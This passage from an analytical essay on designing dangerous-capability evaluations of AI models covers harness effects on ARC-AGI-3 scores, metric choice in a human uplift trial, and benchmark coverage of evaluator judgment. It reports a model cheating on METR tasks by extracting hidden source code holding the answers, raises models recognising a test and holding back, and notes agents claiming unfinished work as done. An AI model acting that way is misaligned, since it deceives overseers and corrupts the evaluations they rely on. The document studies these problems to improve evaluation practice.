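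### How hard to elicit

NIST advises evaluators to get the best performance they can from a model by adjusting the prompts and scaffold, and by fine-tuning it if that helps. Attackers may still have more time or money than the evaluators, so NIST also advises allowing for this gap when interpreting the results.

Two recent scores show how much the scaffold can affect results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal. The same problem arises there, although the benchmark doesn't test dangerous abilities. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model in two harnesses (scaffolds). The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long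 conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different harnesses and effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points. Reasoning effort heavily affects the score in the Standard harness but hardly changes it in the other.

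ARC Prize treats both scores as valid measures of different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, so the models can be compared. The other harness measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the higher score would usually be more relevant, since an attacker with access to those features would use them. An evaluator who chose the Standard harness for fairness would have underestimated the model without seeing any sign of a problem in the run.

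Too much elicitation can also mislead. If evaluators try fifty prompts on the same questions and report the best score, some of that score is luck. The International Network calls tuning on the reported data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators shouldn't look at the final-score questions until they have finished tuning.

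### The metric and the threshold

Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial's main measure, whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not significant.

Other measures from the same trial suggest that language models helped. Because so few people finished, the team later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that novices with language models were about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as those without them. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true ratio with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. People with language models also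 got further through the intermediate steps.

"AI gives novices no significant help" and "AI probably helps novices by about 40%" would both be accurate headlines. The registered measure deserves more weight as a test, because the team couldn't have chosen it to suit the data. But the later analysis may be more useful for estimating the size of the effect, since nine successes in total provide very little information.

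If 5 in 100 novices would succeed without AI, a 1.4-fold increase means 7 in 100 would succeed with it. Two more successes might be tolerable for a minor crime but not for a weapon that could kill thousands. How large an increase is acceptable depends on how bad the harm is and how many people would attempt it, and an experiment on the model can't measure either.

How to score repeated attempts depends on what evaluators assume about the actor. A model that breaks into the mock network in 10% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The 65% figure is relevant if the gang can keep trying unnoticed, and the 10% figure if a failed attempt alerts the hospital. The International Network advises choosing a metric that fits the purpose and mentions worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

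### Cheating and invalid runs

METR (2026) had to decide how to count cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

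| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Each rule is defensible. Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the model didn't solve the task, though it might have been able to without cheating. Leaving those attempts out avoids guessing whether it could have, but METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes would be right if only the outcome mattered. In a test of hacking, finding a hole in the test environment might even be good evidence of hacking ability.

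Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 60% if they are excluded, and 80% if they count as successes. If the danger threshold is 50%, whether the model crosses it depends on how cheating is scored.

METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates robust. It concluded from other evidence, including scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. That seems reasonable, but it means the time horizon did little to support the conclusion.

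Dropouts cause a similar problem in trials with people. Hong and colleagues' main analysis counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the trial. On one of the five tasks, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, against 55.3% without, a difference just short of significant (P = 0.059). Among only those who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The team reported both results and had registered one main outcome in advance, so the discrepancy isn't a sign of manipulation.

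### A low score

If the model breaks into only 2 of 20 mock networks, it may lack the ability. It may also have refused some requests, lost its notes because of a scaffold setting, or recognised the test and held back. The mock networks may have been harder to break into than a hospital's, or the company hosting the model may have been running a degraded version, which the International Network lists as a known problem. The Network recommends reading transcripts, especially of failed runs, and checking that early results roughly agree with published scores.

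A low score can also come from a test that was too small to reliably detect an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the language-model group to complete the core tasks. Only five people in the internet group did, so the language-model group would have needed 13 successes out of 77, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate, to pass the usual 5% significance test. The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. The team estimated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

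Hong and colleagues also caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models and tools had since appeared. For a developer deciding whether to release a model in late 2026, the trial is more useful as an example of careful design than as evidence that the risk is low.

### Why mistakes are hard to notice

An agent that replicates a paper badly usually gets a number that disagrees with the paper. The disagreement shows that somebody should look for a mistake, though it doesn't identify the mistake. If someone building a new evaluation picks the wrong ability to measure, an unfair comparison group or a weak scaffold, the code still runs and produces a plausible number, and there is no published result to check it against.

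OpenAI caught such an error in GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company was puzzled by the low score because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. The two settings retain the model's reasoning and condense long conversations. OpenAI had outside evidence that the score was too low and a commercial reason to want a higher one. A company has much less reason to question a low score on a test of weapons knowledge.

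A faulty comparison can also get published. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first came from the Provider Adapter harness and the second from the Standard one. TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still a large improvement. Readers could find the mistake because ARC Prize had run Astra in both harnesses and labelled the results, but most evaluations don't have a second set of results to check against.

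Evaluators can create partial substitutes for a published result. One is a prediction made in advance. Hong and colleagues expected far more people to finish than did, and they learned from the difference that their test was weaker than planned. Another is a check with a known answer, such as asking an expert to break into the mock network. If she fails too, the network is probably too hard. NIST also suggests comparing test results with what people have actually done with similar models already in use. But if nobody has misused a model, perhaps nobody has tried, so this evidence is weakest for rare and severe harms.

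### Which steps the four benchmarks test

In the next table, "partly" means that the agent has to exercise some of the judgement that the step requires.

| Step | CORE-Bench | PaperBench | MLE-bench | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the harm and the actor | No | No | No | No |
| Choose the ability that matters | No | No | No | No |
| Choose a safe stand-in | No | No | No | No |
| Set the comparison group | No | No | No | No |
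| Decide how hard to elicit | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Fix the metric and threshold | No | No | No | No |
| Decide how to count cheating and invalid runs | No | No | No | No |
| Interpret a low score | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Elicitation is the judgment that the benchmarks come closest to testing. RE-Bench's Rust task has the agent write a scaffold for another model, which is elicitation on a small scale. On MLE-bench, an agent does better if it keeps the data it uses for tuning separate from the data it uses to choose its final attempt, much as the International Network recommends. But neither benchmark tests whether an agent can judge how much effort a real attacker would make, or when further tuning would make an evaluation unrealistic.

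The benchmarks test less of what evaluators need to interpret a low score. On three of them, an agent that gets a disappointing result has to find the cause, which is often a bug. Evaluators need the same skill when a model does badly, but they also have to decide when to stop looking for bugs and conclude that the model lacks the ability. None of the four benchmarks gives credit for that conclusion.

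RE-Bench gives the agent opportunities to exploit the scoring function, and METR's staff decide afterwards what counts as cheating. The agent therefore doesn't make the judgment that an evaluator has to make. It could resist every opportunity to cheat and still not know how to treat another model's cheating.

### Leaving the decisions to people

One could argue that leaving these judgments untested matters little if people keep making them and agents only carry them out. Specialists could choose the actor, the stand-in and the threshold, write a detailed plan, and hand it to an agent. Anthropic divided the work roughly this way in its weak-to-strong project.

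Replication scores are much more useful under this arrangement. A high score on CORE-Bench supports asking an agent to rerun an evaluation whose code already works, for instance to check a company's reported score. A high score on the full version of PaperBench would support asking it to program an evaluation from a written plan. Scores on MLE-bench and RE-Bench are relevant to elicitation, provided people hold back the data used for the final score, as the AIRA2 team did.

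Using agents for execution could save a lot of human work. Suppose an evaluation takes 100 hours of human work, 20 for decisions and 80 for execution. If agents take over the execution and people spend 15 hours checking it, the human work falls to 35 hours. People can't skip the checking, because in the follow-up papers that Lee and colleagues studied, agents often claimed to have finished work that they hadn't done. Agents also can't do some kinds of execution. An agent could write the analysis code for a trial like Hong and colleagues', but 153 people would still have to come to the laboratory for eight weeks.

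The division is also less clear than it sounds, because some decisions only come up once the work has started. Hong and colleagues added an easier pass mark for their first task on the second day, after few participants had met the original one. METR had to deal with an unusual amount of cheating after it had collected the runs. The settings that tripled OpenAI's score could have been mistaken for technical details. The four benchmarks don't reward an agent for stopping to ask, but an agent doing this work would have to recognise that each of these cases needed a decision and bring it to a person, instead of choosing whatever kept the run going.

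People make these decisions badly too, as the overestimates in Hong and colleagues' planning show. But they can register their choices before the data arrive and ask other specialists to criticise them. An agent could do the equivalent by logging every choice the plan didn't settle, so that the person responsible can reverse it before anyone relies on the score.
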